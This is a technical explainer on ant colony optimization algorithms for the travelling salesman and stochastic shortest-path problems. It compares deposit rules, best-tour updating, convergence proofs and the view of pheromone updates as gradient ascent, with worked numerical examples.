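Setting α to 0 removes the pheromone's influence, so the ants search independently, with a preference for nearby cities. Colorni and colleagues tried this on Oliver30 in 1992 with β = 1. Their chart appears to show an average tour length of 651.2, which is 52 percent longer than the 427.4 with α = 1. In the 1996 paper, Dorigo and colleagues tested combinations of the two exponents and found the best-known tour with four of them: α = 1 with β at 1, 2 or 5, and α = 0.5 with β = 5. The ants did not find very good tours when pheromone had too little weight, and they soon all built the same mediocre tour when it had too much.

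A second test used 16 cities in a 4 × 4 grid with a spacing of 10, where the shortest tour has length 160. With α = 1, the colony found a tour of that length. With α = 0, the best tour seems to have stayed at about 168, the length of a tour with two diagonal steps, for 2,000 rounds. These runs suggest that using pheromone at all matters far more than the exact deposit rule, at least when β is low.

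On very easy problems even that is not true. With only 10 cities, ant-density and ant-quantity found the shortest tour in three or four rounds whenever β was at least 1. Ten ants build only 30 or 40 tours in that time, out of 181,440 possible tours. Colorni and colleagues got the same result with every value of α they used, including 0, so the distances alone were enough to guide the ants to the shortest tour.

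More recent work shows that local hints still have to be reconciled when they are better. *HeatACO* (Lin, Mei and Zhang, 2026) used neural networks that score each edge by how likely it is to be in a good tour. The scores often favour more than two edges at the same city, or edges that would close a loop before the tour is complete. On maps with 500 cities, accepting the highest-ranked edges that still fit produced tours 11 to 76 percent longer than the shortest, depending on the network. *HeatACO* added the scores as a third factor in the ants' choice formula and deposited 1/L on one good tour per round, which reduced the excess to between 0.8 and 4.7 percent.

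Besides pheromone, those two methods differ in how many tours they build. The first builds one, while the ants build as many as 160,000. But the scores also help the ants. Without them, the same colony ended up 6.1 percent above the shortest tour.

### Runs without heuristic information

If β is 0, the ants ignore distance when they choose a step. With this setting, ant-density and ant-quantity consistently failed to find the shortest tour on the 10-city problem. With β at 0.5, they found it in 12.4 rounds on average.

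Reports differ on how ant-cycle fails with β = 0. The 1991 paper reports "no convergence at all", while the 1999 survey by Dorigo and colleagues describes a colony that quickly stagnates on a tour that is usually far from the shortest. The value of α may explain the difference, since high values produced stagnation in the other experiments. In either case, the deposit rule alone did not lead the ants to good tours, even though it used the length of every tour they built.

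In the extreme case of ant-density with β = 0, neither the choice formula nor the deposit rule contains any distance, so moving the cities would not change how likely the colony is to settle on any particular sequence of them. Any preference that develops is due to chance, as on the bridge with two equal branches. The program would still return the shortest tour it found.

This is also why the comparison at β = 5 provides little evidence about the deposit rules themselves. Even under ant-density, the ants used distances at every step.

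### What an ant does with the length of its tour

The claim that no ant in such a system represents the objective could mean that no ant ever has the length of a complete tour. For ant-cycle, whether this is true again depends on how the programmer divided up the code. The 1999 pseudocode includes the evaluation in the ant's life cycle, while in the 1996 pseudocode the main program computes every length after all the ants have finished.

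They could also mean that no ant chooses its steps by the length of the complete tour, which is true of both versions. An ant uses the evaluation of its finished tour only to set the size of its deposit, and the program then deletes the ant. Tours are compared on the edges, where deposits of different sizes add up.

Ants still have partial access to the objective while they are choosing. Each ant reads edge lengths one at a time, so it sees the terms of the objective function's sum but not the total.

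### Where Ant System's objective is

Under all three rules, the program computes the cost of a tour once, after the ant's last move. What differs is which components use the result. Under ant-cycle, both the deposit rule and the record of the shortest tour use it. Under ant-density and ant-quantity, only the record does, and in the basic algorithm the record has no effect on later ants. (A variant in the 1996 paper adds extra pheromone to the recorded tour, an idea that later algorithms took much further.)

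In the square, replacing ant-density with ant-cycle is enough to create a preference for the best tour, provided that the ants start without a bias. Raising β to 5 is enough to overturn that preference. Ant-cycle's objective therefore enters the search through the deposit rule, but β also affects which tours the colony settles on.

Designers who want a different objective therefore often have to change the program in two places. *Ant Colony Optimisation applied to the Travelling Santa Problem* (2025) minimizes a journey's energy use instead of its length. The deposit depends on the total energy of an ant's tour, and the heuristic information is one divided by the work needed for the next leg. If only the deposit rule had changed, the ants would still have favoured short legs, including any that take a lot of energy.

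In other problems the two components are easier to tell apart. Dorigo and colleagues also applied Ant System to job-shop scheduling, where the aim is to finish the last of a set of factory jobs as early as possible. The heuristic information comes from a rule of thumb, such as giving priority to the operation that takes longest. This information is not a term in the objective function, and a designer has to find a suitable rule for each new problem. In their 1996 paper, they describe this as one of the hardest parts of applying the method.

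Some recent programs search for such rules automatically. *TIDE* (2026) uses language models to design the function that produces the heuristic information. *RefineEvo* (2026) also evolves this function and leaves evaporation and deposits in their standard form. With the heuristic it discovered, the colony typically improved faster in the early rounds and ended with better solutions. In such systems, the objective helps shape the heuristic information before a run begins, because the designers judge each candidate function by the solutions that ants build with it.

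## Ant Colony System and MAX-MIN Ant System: a central record of the best tour

Ant System saves the shortest tour it has found, but the saved tour does not influence later ants. In one of their 1996 experiments, Dorigo and colleagues changed this by adding e · Q/L* to the pheromone on each edge of the best-so-far tour after every round, where L* is that tour's length and e is a number the designer chooses. This has the same effect as sending e additional ants along the best-so-far tour in every round, and the researchers called these imaginary ants elitist.

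On the 30-city problem Oliver30, a moderate number of elitist ants helped the colony find better tours, or the same tours in fewer rounds. With eight, it consistently reached the best-known tour in fewer than 400 rounds. Larger numbers made the results worse because they drew the colony early in the run toward tours that were good but not the best. Eight elitist ants added to 30 ordinary ones supply about a fifth of the pheromone in each round, and 30 would supply at least half.

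Two later algorithms, Ant Colony System and MAX-MIN Ant System, dropped the ordinary deposits. At the end of each round, the program adds pheromone to a single tour, which it chooses by comparing lengths.

### Ant Colony System

Ant System took too long on maps with more than about 30 cities. Dorigo and Gambardella (1997), in *Ant Colony System*, changed three of its rules to make it faster.

The first change is that an ant, with probability 0.9, takes the edge with the highest product of pheromone and heuristic information (with β = 2). Otherwise, it draws an edge at random using Ant System's formula.

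The second change concerns deposits. After the ants have finished their tours, the program updates only the edges of the best-so-far tour:

τ ← (1 − ρ) · τ + ρ / L*

The third is a local rule, which applies during construction. Whenever an ant crosses an edge, the program immediately changes that edge's value:

τ ← (1 − ρ) · τ + ρ · τ₀

Here τ₀ is the starting value of every edge. It equals one divided by the product of the number of cities and the length of a nearest-neighbour tour. Dorigo and Gambardella set ρ to 0.1 in both rules and used ten ants.

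The two updates change pheromone in opposite directions. At the end of a round, the pheromone on each edge of the best-so-far tour moves a tenth of the way toward 1/L*, which on Oliver30 is about 40 times τ₀. Each time an ant crosses an edge, the pheromone there moves a tenth of the way back toward τ₀. If an edge has reached 1/L* and all ten ants cross it in the same round, it loses almost two thirds of its pheromone before the next deposit restores part of the loss. Popular edges thus become less attractive to later ants, and Dorigo and Gambardella observed that their ants never converged on a common tour.

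They also tested the algorithm without the local rule. Over 25 runs on Oliver30, the average result rose from 424.74 to 427.31. The effect was larger on a 48-city problem in which distances depend on the direction of travel, where the average went from 1.4 to 6.1 percent above the shortest tour. A version in which each crossing only removed pheromone, without the pull toward τ₀, did about as badly, at 5.4 percent. The local rule never uses the length of the tour under construction, so it affects how well the colony searches but provides no information about which tours are short.

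### MAX-MIN Ant System

Stützle and Hoos (2000), in *MAX–MIN Ant System*, also let only one tour deposit pheromone, but they usually chose the iteration-best tour. Pheromone evaporates on every edge, and each edge of the chosen tour then gains one divided by the tour's length. To prevent stagnation, the program sets a minimum and a maximum pheromone value and resets any value outside these bounds to the nearer one.

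The maximum follows from the update rule. If an edge receives a deposit of 1/L in every round, its value rises until evaporation removes as much as the deposit adds, at 1/(ρL). The program uses the best-so-far length for L and recalculates the maximum whenever it finds a shorter tour.

The designer sets the minimum by first deciding how often an ant should rebuild the best tour once the colony has converged, meaning that one edge at each choice has the maximum value and all the others have the minimum. Stützle and Hoos normally used 5 percent. On a map with 100 cities, an ant must then choose the maximum-value edge about 97 percent of the time, since 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is roughly 0.05. If an ant typically has 50 options and distances are ignored, the minimum is about 1/1,600 of the maximum. A converged colony therefore still varies the best tour, departing from it at about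 three choices per tour on average.

MAX-MIN Ant System starts every edge at the maximum pheromone level. With an evaporation rate of 0.02, the first round creates differences of only about 2 percent between edges. If edges started at the minimum, the first deposit could make an edge more than six times as attractive as its neighbours. On a 318-city map, the final tours were on average 0.75 percent longer than the shortest tour when runs started at the maximum, and 1.68 percent longer when they started at the minimum. On a 51-city map, the choice made almost no difference.

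### What best-tour updating changes

Stützle and Hoos compared the algorithms on standard maps, allowing each algorithm 10,000 tours per city. The table gives the average excess over the shortest tour.

| Algorithm | 51 cities | 100 cities | 198 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant System | 2.7% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Ant System with elitist ants | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Ant Colony System | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
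| MAX-MIN Ant System | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The first two rows are the most informative, because those algorithms differ only in the extra deposit for the best-so-far tour. That deposit alone removed between half and four fifths of the excess. The other algorithms also differ in how ants choose or in their parameters, and the Ant Colony System results come from an earlier publication. Stützle and Hoos used as many elitist ants as there were cities, which worked best in their tests, although on Oliver30 the best number had been well below the number of cities. How much extra deposit is too much evidently depends on the problem and the other settings.

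In a second experiment, Stützle and Hoos compared depositing pheromone on the iteration-best tour with depositing it on the best-so-far tour. They ran MAX-MIN Ant System each way, with and without the lower bound on pheromone. Each run built 2,500 tours per city, and they averaged the results over 25 runs.

| Rewarded tour | Lower bound | 51 cities | 100 cities | 198 cities | 318 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
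| Iteration-best | Yes | 0.43% | 0.26% | 1.09% | 0.75% |
| Iteration-best | No | 0.43% | 0.43% | 1.70% | 1.43% |
| Best-so-far | Yes | 0.75% | 0.64% | 2.26% | 2.08% |
| Best-so-far | No | 1.89% | 2.50% | 4.40% | 6.02% |

Rewarding the best-so-far tour gave worse results on every map than rewarding the iteration-best tour, and much worse results without the lower bound on pheromone, because the colony concentrates on one tour before it has tried enough others. The iteration-best tour changes from round to round, so deposits reach more edges.

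Dorigo and Gambardella made the same comparison in Ant Colony System and found hardly any difference, with a slight advantage for the best-so-far tour. The two results are probably compatible. Ant Colony System's local rule weakens the edges that ants use most, which offsets some of the concentration that best-so-far updating causes. The rule also stops pheromone from falling below τ₀.

The better choice can also change during a run. When Stützle and Hoos added local search and moved to larger maps, iteration-best updating alone took too long to converge. They got the best results by shifting gradually from iteration-best to best-so-far updating. The iteration-best tour received every deposit for the first 25 rounds. The best-so-far tour then received every fifth deposit, later every third and every second, and all of them after round 250.

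Evaporation involves a similar trade-off. Faster evaporation produced better tours in short runs, because the colony concentrated sooner on the good tours it had found, but slower evaporation produced better tours in long runs. One setting can therefore apply more optimization pressure than another over 1,000 tours but less over 100,000.

### Why good tours are a useful guide

Concentrating on the best tour helps only if better tours tend to lie near it. Stützle and Hoos checked this on six maps with 318 to 2,392 cities. For each map, they collected 2,500 tours that local search could not improve and counted how many edges of each were missing from the nearest known optimal tour. On average, only 12 to 26 percent of the edges differed. Shorter tours also tended to share more edges with an optimal tour, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.63.

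Some problems lack this structure. In the quadratic assignment problem, the task is to place facilities at locations so that facilities with heavy traffic between them are close together. For two randomly generated instances, the correlation between a solution's cost and its distance from the best-known solution was only about 0.02. Typical solutions from local search put at least 98 percent of the facilities in different places from the best-known solution. A record of the best solution is still accurate in such instances, but its parts give ants almost no information about where a better solution might be. Stützle and Hoos therefore expected ant algorithms to do poorly on them. In real-life instances, they usually found a significant correlation.

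### Gutjahr's convergence proof

Walter Gutjahr gave the first proof that an ant algorithm converges to an optimal solution, using a simplified algorithm called Graph-based Ant System. *Convergence and Running Time of Time-dependent Ant Colony Algorithms* (Manthey, van Rhijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument for a closely related version. In this version, all edges start with equal pheromone values that sum to 1. After each round, every edge loses a fraction ρ of its pheromone, and the program divides the total lost equally among the edges of the best-so-far solution.

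The argument has four steps:

1. Until an ant builds an optimal solution, the worst that can happen to an edge of that solution is that it evaporates in every round and never receives a deposit. This sets a floor under its pheromone value in each round.
2. To build the optimal solution, an ant has to choose each of its edges in turn. Multiplying the floors for these edges gives a minimum chance of success for each ant.
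3. Multiplying the corresponding chances of failure over all ants and rounds gives an upper limit on the chance that no ant ever succeeds.
4. After the first success, no later solution can replace the recorded one, since none is cheaper. All further deposits go to its edges, and the pheromone on other edges evaporates.

With a constant evaporation rate, the limit in step 3 does not fall to zero. Suppose that one ant per round chooses between a short and a long edge, each with a value of 0.5, and that ρ is 0.5. Each time an ant takes the long edge, the value of the short one halves, first to 0.25, then to 0.125, and so on. The chance that no ant ever takes the short edge is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 percent. With ρ = 0.1 it is about 0.3 percent. Slower evaporation can make failure arbitrarily unlikely, but never impossible.

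Ants that ignored the pheromone and chose by coin toss would be certain to try the short edge eventually. Manthey and colleagues make the general point that Graph-based Ant System with a constant rate may never find the optimum, while ants that choose every step uniformly at random find it with probability 1.

Gutjahr's original proof also required the problem to have a single optimal solution. *A generalized convergence result for the graph-based ant system metaheuristic* removed that condition, but the probability of convergence still only came arbitrarily close to 1. To reach exactly 1, Gutjahr proposed two schedules. The first reduces the evaporation rate during the run. Manthey and colleagues prove that a rate of a/k in round k works if a is small enough for the size of the solution. Evaporation is then slow enough for an ant to find the optimum eventually, but continues long enough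 to clear the pheromone from all edges outside it. The second schedule keeps the evaporation rate constant and sets a minimum pheromone value that falls very slowly, in proportion to 1/log k.

### The proof with a fixed minimum

*A short convergence proof for a class of ant colony optimization algorithms* (Stützle and Dorigo, 2002) covered algorithms closer to those in use, with best-so-far updating and a fixed minimum pheromone value. Evaporation keeps every pheromone value below some maximum, so even an edge at the minimum has a share of the pheromone at each choice that never falls below a fixed positive level. An ant therefore has a positive chance of taking any allowed edge, and a chance of at least p > 0 of building any particular complete solution. The chance that t solutions all miss the optimum is at most (1 − p)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows. Once an ant has found an optimal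 solution, the pheromone on its edges exceeds that on all other edges after a finite number of rounds.

This guarantees that the record will eventually hold an optimal solution, but not that the ants will all build it, because the pheromone minimum keeps every solution possible throughout the run. The ants converge only if the minimum falls toward zero, as in Gutjahr's second schedule.

To show that the search can find the optimum, this argument relies only on every solution having a nonzero probability. Blind random search also meets that condition, usually by a wider margin. With 10 cities, a random tour has a 1 in 181,440 chance of being the shortest. Suppose instead that ants follow only MAX-MIN Ant System's pheromone, with the 5 percent setting, which for 10 cities makes the maximum pheromone level about 11.45 times the minimum. In the worst case, which the guarantee must cover, every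 edge of the shortest tour is at the minimum and every other edge is at the maximum. An ant would then build the shortest tour about once in 6.7 trillion attempts.

Real colonies do far better than this because the pheromone usually favours many edges of the shortest tour. The proof does not use this effect. It would still hold if the program rewarded long tours, as long as the program kept the minimum pheromone level and saved the shortest tour separately. Convergence of this kind is therefore no evidence of optimization pressure.

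Algorithms that are guaranteed to succeed eventually can also differ greatly in speed. Manthey and colleagues adapted both of Gutjahr's schedules to the problem of finding the shortest path to one destination from every point on a map. An ant starts from each point and updates only the pheromone on the edges leaving that point. With a falling evaporation rate, the number of rounds on some maps grows at least exponentially in the square root of the number of points. With a slowly falling pheromone minimum and a fixed evaporation rate, the expected number of rounds grows no faster than about the fourth power of the number of points, times a logarithm.

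### When the same path has different costs

The proofs rely on a recorded cost remaining valid. If travel times vary, the best time on record may only reflect a lucky trip.

Suppose path A always takes 10 minutes, while path B takes 5 or 25 minutes with equal chance. B's average is 15 minutes, so a designer who wants short average times would prefer A. After five trips along B, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one took 5 minutes. Once that happens, the record is 5 minutes, no trip along A can beat it, and every later deposit goes to B. A minimum pheromone value keeps some ants on A, but their trips add no pheromone.

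In this example, the record minimizes the best time a path can produce, although nobody wrote that objective into the program. Using the iteration-best path instead doesn't solve the problem. If five ants take each path in a round and their times vary independently, there is again a 97 percent chance that the fastest ant took B.

Dropping the comparison and letting every ant deposit one divided by its travel time, as in Ant System, does not solve the problem either. A trip along A earns 0.1, while trips along B earn 1/5 or 1/25, which averages 0.12. B therefore receives more pheromone per trip, even though its trips take longer on average. If each ant instead deposits 30 minus its travel time, A earns 20 and B averages 15, so A receives more. These rules all reward faster trips, but they can favor different paths because each averages varying travel times in a different way.

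### Two studies of noisy shortest paths

In *Ant Colony Optimization for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Horoba and Sudholt (2010) analysed ants on networks with random edge delays. They proved an upper bound on the time the ants need to find an approximately shortest path when the delays are independent. They also constructed a network on which the ants cannot find even a reasonable approximation in exponential time. If the delays on all edges are perfectly correlated, the ants find shortest paths efficiently.

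A third path, C, shows how much correlation can matter. It has ten edges, each of which takes 0.5 or 2.5 minutes with equal chance. Like B, it takes 15 minutes on average and 5 at best. If the edges vary independently, a 5-minute trip happens once in 1,024 attempts on average, because all ten must be fast. If they vary together, it happens half the time. A record of best times therefore tends to favour paths whose variation comes from a few edges, even when their averages are no better.

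Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann (2018), in *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, describe the goal in such models as finding the best solution to the problem without noise. They summarize an analysis of noisy paths in which each edge has a real length that noise can only increase. The ants approximate the shortest paths if all other paths are longer by a sufficient margin, which depends on the expected noise. On this view, B might be a 5-minute path with occasional delays, and a record that keeps B would be correct. Whether keeping B is a mistake depends on whether the designer cares about the path's undisturbed length or travellers' expected time.

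Doerr, Hota and Kötzing (2012), in *Ants easily solve stochastic shortest path problems*, aimed to minimize expected path length and changed the algorithm slightly. Whenever an ant proposes a new path, the program re-evaluates the recorded path before comparing the two, so one lucky evaluation can't keep a path on record forever. They proved that under mild conditions the ants efficiently find the paths with the shortest expected length. The algorithm doesn't converge in the usual sense, since the record can always change.

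With A and B, re-evaluation keeps B from holding the record permanently, but it does not favor A. If B is on record and an ant proposes A, B's new time is 25 half the time, and A replaces it. If A is on record and an ant proposes B, B's time is 5 half the time, and B returns. If ants propose each path equally often, each holds the record about half the time. If B took 5 minutes on 60 percent of trips, its average would be 13, still worse than A's, but B would win 60 percent of the comparisons. A single fresh comparison favors the path that is faster more often, even if its average time is higher. The conditions in the theorem therefore matter, and finding the best path is a weaker result than keeping it on record.

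A program can get closer to the average by measuring each path several times, which is called resampling. The mean of ten trips along B is below 10 minutes in only about 5 percent of cases. But a single low mean is enough to make a permanent record wrong, and after 50 such attempts there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of B's means was below 10. The program has to keep re-evaluating the record as well, and each comparison then takes 20 evaluations instead of one.

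Other designs keep no record of the best tour. Roostapour and colleagues also report a variant of MAX-MIN Ant System in which ants deposit pheromone in proportion to solution quality. On simple test functions, its running time grows only linearly with the variance of the noise.

### Where the objective is now

Like Ant System, both algorithms compute the length of each tour once, after the ant's last move. But a central step then compares the lengths and passes only one tour to the deposit rule.

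If that comparison were reversed to save the longest tour instead of the shortest, Ant System's ants would behave exactly as before, and only the final answer would be wrong. In Ant Colony System, all deposits would go to long tours, and the colony would move toward them as far as its bias toward short edges allowed.

Tour length affected Ant System's pheromone only through the size of the deposit, which has since become much less important. Graph-based Ant System deposits the same total amount of pheromone in each round, regardless of the solution's cost. Ant-density also ignored cost when it set the size of its deposits, but in that algorithm every ant made a deposit. Graph-based Ant System rewards only the lowest-cost solution found so far, so cost still determines where its pheromone goes.

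The colony still needs pheromone to turn the chosen tour into new ones, and because the pheromone evaporates gradually, it keeps traces of earlier choices. Theorists often study a simplified MAX-MIN Ant System with one ant per round. Roostapour and colleagues note that at an evaporation rate of 1, this version resembles the simplest evolutionary algorithms, which keep one solution, vary it randomly, and accept the new solution if it is at least as good. At that rate the pheromone depends only on the recorded solution, so the colony acts as a single optimizer.

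## The pheromone update as gradient ascent

Ant System and its successors look like searches for a short tour. Meuleau and Dorigo, in *Ant Colony Optimization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2002), treated the pheromone values as the thing to optimize instead. Any setting of these values gives each tour a certain probability, and so determines the average quality of the tours that ants will build. A program can raise this average by repeatedly changing the pheromone values in the direction that increases it fastest. That direction is the gradient, and the procedure is gradient ascent. (The title has "descent" because that is the usual term in machine learning, but the algorithm maximizes.)

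Christian Blum's 2005 tutorial *Ant Colony Optimization* has an example small enough to calculate by hand. Two branches of lengths 3 and 5 connect a nest to food. Ants choose between them in proportion to their pheromone, and an ant's solution has a quality of one divided by the length of its branch. If a share p of the ants takes the short branch, the average quality is

F = p/3 + (1 − p)/5

With equal pheromone on both branches, F is 0.267. It reaches its maximum, 0.333, when every ant takes the short branch.

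### Deriving the gradient

For the travelling salesman problem, F is the sum of P(h)/L(h) over all tours h, where P(h) is the probability that an ant builds the tour and L(h) is its length. Changing a pheromone value τ changes the probabilities but not the lengths, so the slope of F is

∂F/∂τ = Σ ∂P(h)/∂τ · 1/L(h)

Ants can't estimate this sum directly, because it weights the tours by the derivatives of their probabilities and not by the probabilities themselves. But the derivative of any positive quantity equals the quantity times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

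∂F/∂τ = Σ P(h) · T(h)/L(h), where T(h) = ∂ ln P(h)/∂τ

The right-hand side is the average of T/L over the tours that ants build. Meuleau and Dorigo call T the eligibility trace. It is easy to compute because a tour's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the ants choose by pheromone alone, the trace for the edge from city i to city j is:

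- (1 − p)/τ if the ant went from i to j
- −p/τ if it could have gone from i to j but chose another city
- 0 if it had already visited j when it reached i

Here p is the probability of choosing j at that moment.

Computing the gradient exactly would require going through every possible tour, which would already identify the shortest one. Stochastic gradient ascent uses a random estimate instead. The gradient is the average of T/L over ants' tours, so T/L for one ant's tour is an unbiased estimate of it.

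Suppose each branch of the bridge has a pheromone value of 0.5. The true gradient is +0.067 for the short branch and −0.067 for the long one. An ant that takes the short branch gives the estimates +0.333 and −0.333, while an ant that takes the long branch gives −0.2 and +0.2. Half the ants therefore give estimates that point the wrong way, but these estimates are smaller, and the average over both cases is exactly the true gradient.

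### The number of ants as a sample size

A program can reduce the error by averaging the estimates of several ants that all choose with the same pheromone values. On the bridge, one ant's estimate points the wrong way 50 percent of the time. The average points the wrong way 17 percent of the time with ten ants and less than 1 percent of the time with a hundred.

In this method, the number of ants is a sample size. A hundred ants walking at once give the same estimate as one ant that walks a hundred times before the program updates the pheromone. Updating after every walk uses the same number of evaluations, but takes a hundred small, noisy steps instead of one accurate step.

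A noisy step can be better than an accurate one. Meuleau and Dorigo note that exact gradient ascent gets trapped at the first local optimum it meets, a setting that no small change improves, while noise sometimes carries the search out of a bad optimum. If the ants act without waiting for each other, one may change pheromone values that another is still using, which biases the gradient estimates slightly. Meuleau and Dorigo expect this bias to be negligible in many applications if the steps are reasonably small.

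### The two updates side by side

The formula above can produce excessively large updates when a branch has little pheromone. Suppose the short branch has a value of 0.001 and the long branch 0.999. The rare ant that takes the short branch gives a gradient estimate of 333, and even a step of one hundredth of that raises the branch's pheromone by 3.3, to more than three times that of the long branch. The update can also make pheromone values negative, which is meaningless when ants choose in proportion to pheromone.

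Meuleau and Dorigo therefore replaced each pheromone value τ in the choice formula with exp(τ). Any real value of τ now gives a positive probability, and the factor 1/τ disappears from the trace. The table compares this version with a common form of Ant System that multiplies deposits by ρ. The step size is λ.

| Edge leaving a city the ant passed through | Ant System | Gradient update |
|---|---|---|
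| The ant took it | + ρ/L − ρτ | + λ(1 − p)/L |
| The ant could have taken it but did not | − ρτ | − λp/L |
| It led to a city already visited | − ρτ | No change |

Ant System removes the same fraction of pheromone from every edge, regardless of tour length. The gradient update has no evaporation. It lowers pheromone only on the edges that the ant considered and rejected, and lowers it more after a good tour than after a bad one. To apply this update, an ant must store its route and the probabilities of all its options at each step.

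The two rules also treat forced moves differently. In the example of four towns on a straight road, suppose an ant builds the tour A–B–C–D–A when all pheromone values are equal and it ignores distance. It has three options at A, two at B, and one at C. Ant System adds ρ/13 to all four edges. The gradient update adds two thirds of λ/13 to A–B and half of λ/13 to B–C, but nothing to C–D or D–A, because the ant had no alternative there. The gradient update therefore avoids a weakness of Ant System, in which an ant reinforces long edges that it took only because no other city was left.

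Meuleau and Dorigo present their algorithm as a new use of REINFORCE, a method Ronald Williams published in 1992 for training systems that make random choices and then receive a reward. REINFORCE makes the choices that preceded a reward more likely, in proportion to the reward. Here the choices are an ant's steps, and the reward is 1/L.

Each estimate is now bounded, but the pheromone values can still grow without limit, because a tour reaches a probability of 1 only when some values are infinite. Meuleau and Dorigo conjecture that the algorithm would converge to a local optimum if the designer capped the values or penalized large ones. Even then, a local optimum of F need not correspond to the shortest tour.

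### The cross-entropy method and model-based search

Dorigo, Zlochin and colleagues (2002) derived pheromone updates in two ways, from gradient ascent and from the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method selects the parameter values that would have made the good solutions in the latest sample most probable, weighting each solution by its quality. If six ants take the short branch of the bridge and four take the long one, the total quality is 6/3 = 2.0 for the short branch and 4/5 = 0.8 for the long one. The method then gives the short branch a probability of 2.0/2.8, or 71 percent. On this bridge, Ant System with an evaporation rate of 1 gives the same probability, because only the new deposits remain.

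Blum's tutorial classes both methods as model-based search, a family that Zlochin and colleagues described in 2004. Algorithms in this family draw solutions from a probabilistic model and then use them to adjust the model. In ant colony optimization, the pheromone values are the model's parameters. The algorithm improves a distribution so that excellent solutions become more likely, although the user wants only one.

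### What evaporation does on two branches

Ant System doesn't follow the gradient exactly, but on the bridge its average update is simple enough to compare with it. Let S be the sum of the two pheromone values. The short branch has the value τ₁, so an ant takes it with probability τ₁/S and then adds ρ/3. On average, τ₁ changes by

ρ · (τ₁/(3S) − τ₁)

Dividing by τ₁ gives a relative growth rate of ρ/(3S) − ρ. The rate for the long branch is ρ/(5S) − ρ. The ratio of the short branch's pheromone to the long branch's therefore grows at a relative rate of

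(ρ/S) · (1/3 − 1/5)

The −ρ from evaporation is the same for both branches and cancels, so all of the preference comes from the deposits.

With both pheromone values at 0.5 and ρ at 0.1, one average update reduces the short branch to 0.467 and the long branch to 0.460. Both fall because the deposits are too small to keep their sum at 1, but the ratio of short to long rises by 1.4 percent. The sum then settles at about the average deposit quality, between 0.27 and 0.33, and the ratio grows by 4 to 5 percent with each ant.

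Bliman, Bhaya and colleagues (2014), in *Convergence results for continuous-time dynamics arising in ant colony optimization*, solved the equations for this average behavior for any number of parallel paths. In their solution, the short branch of the bridge reaches 90 percent of the traffic after about 61 ants if the evaporation rate ρ is 0.1, and after about 606 if it is 0.01.

Without evaporation, and with deposits of 1/L, the pheromone sum would grow without limit and each new deposit would have less effect. The ratio of pheromone on the short branch to pheromone on the long one would still rise, but the total number of ants would eventually have to grow about sixfold for each doubling of that ratio. Evaporation keeps the sum small enough for new deposits to have an effect.

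Bliman and colleagues proved that all the pheromone ends up on the shortest path as long as every path starts with some. In one simulation with ten paths of lengths 1 to 10, this happened even though the longest path started with ten times as much pheromone as the shortest. The speed depends on the lengths of the two shortest paths. The final approach is about 12 times slower for lengths 30 and 31 than for lengths 3 and 5.

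These results describe averages. In a single run with fast evaporation, a few early choices can erase most of the pheromone on the short branch, as in the example used with Gutjahr's proof. Evaporation then makes the outcome depend more on chance, but it still favors neither branch.

### Replicators and learning rules

The average update also describes how the share of ants on each branch changes. If a branch has share p and quality q, its share changes by about (ρ/S) · p · (q − F) per ant, where F is the colony's current average quality. Branches better than this average gain traffic, and worse ones lose it. Evolutionary game theorists use the same equation, called the replicator equation, for types that reproduce at different rates. Bou Ammar, Tuyls and Kaisers (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Ant Colony Optimization*, derived such dynamics for ant algorithms and showed they are equivalent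 to those of Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards.

F therefore rises on average by (ρ/S) times the variance of the ants' solution quality. This is never negative, so Ant System climbs F on a single choice. The gradient update with the exponential choice rule climbs at a different rate. Its speed relative to Ant System's is about 25 times lower when 1 percent of the ants use the short branch than when half of them do.

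Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, found a similar match in a model of the worm *C. elegans* choosing between patches of food. Each worm deposits the same amount of pheromone wherever it goes, regardless of how much food it finds, and chooses a patch with probability proportional to the patch's pheromone multiplied by its fixed attractiveness. The resulting update is the same as in Cross Learning, a simple learning rule that raises the probability of a chosen action in proportion to its reward. But here the "reward" is the patch's attractiveness divided by a total that depends on the pheromone present.

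Heuristic information can affect the pheromone update even when the deposit rule ignores cost. Suppose ants on the bridge deposit a constant amount but use heuristic values of 1/3 for the short branch and 1/5 for the long one. The short branch's pheromone still grows relative to the long branch's, because ants choose the short branch more often than they would from pheromone alone, and each visit adds pheromone. The colony therefore increases the average heuristic value of its choices. On the bridge, that value measures a whole solution, but in the travelling salesman problem it measures only one edge.

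The worm model also shows how such learning can get stuck. In simulations by Vellinger and colleagues, the good patch lost its attractiveness after 100 steps and another patch became good. The swarm moved to the new patch in only 13 percent of runs. A minority of worms that ignored pheromone restored the swarm's ability to switch.

### One divided by length, or minus length

The derivation works for any quality measure, and the choice of measure determines which function the colony climbs. The usual deposit is still proportional to 1/L, as in *Pheromone-Focused Ant Colony Optimization algorithm for path planning* (2026). A designer who wants short tours on average would more naturally maximize −L. Meuleau and Dorigo give the update for this case, which only replaces 1/L with −L.

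Suppose again that path A always takes 10 minutes, while path B takes 5 or 25 with equal chance.

| | Path A | Path B | The colony favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10 | 15 | |
| Average of 1/L | 0.10 | 0.12 | B |
| Average of −L | −10 | −15 | A |

With 1/L deposits, Ant System's pheromone ratio moves toward B at a rate of (ρ/S)(0.12 − 0.10). This problem is separate from the lucky trips that can distort a best-so-far record. The estimates here are unbiased, and more ants would only make the colony favor B more reliably.

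If the reward is −L, it is always negative, so each ant lowers the pheromone value of the path it took and raises that of the other. On average, ants on B lower B's value by more than ants on A lower A's, so A gains. Ant System cannot use this reward, because negative deposits would eventually make pheromone values negative. It can use the earlier deposit of 30 − L, which favours A and is always positive here.

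Adding a constant like 30 to the reward leaves the gradient unchanged, because the traces average to zero. But it affects the speed under Ant System. A reward of 1,000 − L makes the pheromone sum so large that the difference between A and B has roughly a fiftieth of the effect it has with 30 − L.

When every tour has a fixed length, average 1/L and average −L are both highest at the setting where all ants build the shortest tour, but they can rank other settings differently. A colony that builds tours of length 5 and 25 equally often has a higher average 1/L than one that always builds tours of length 10, but a lower average −L. Meuleau and Dorigo warn that the search may perform differently with different functions, even if the functions have the same optima.

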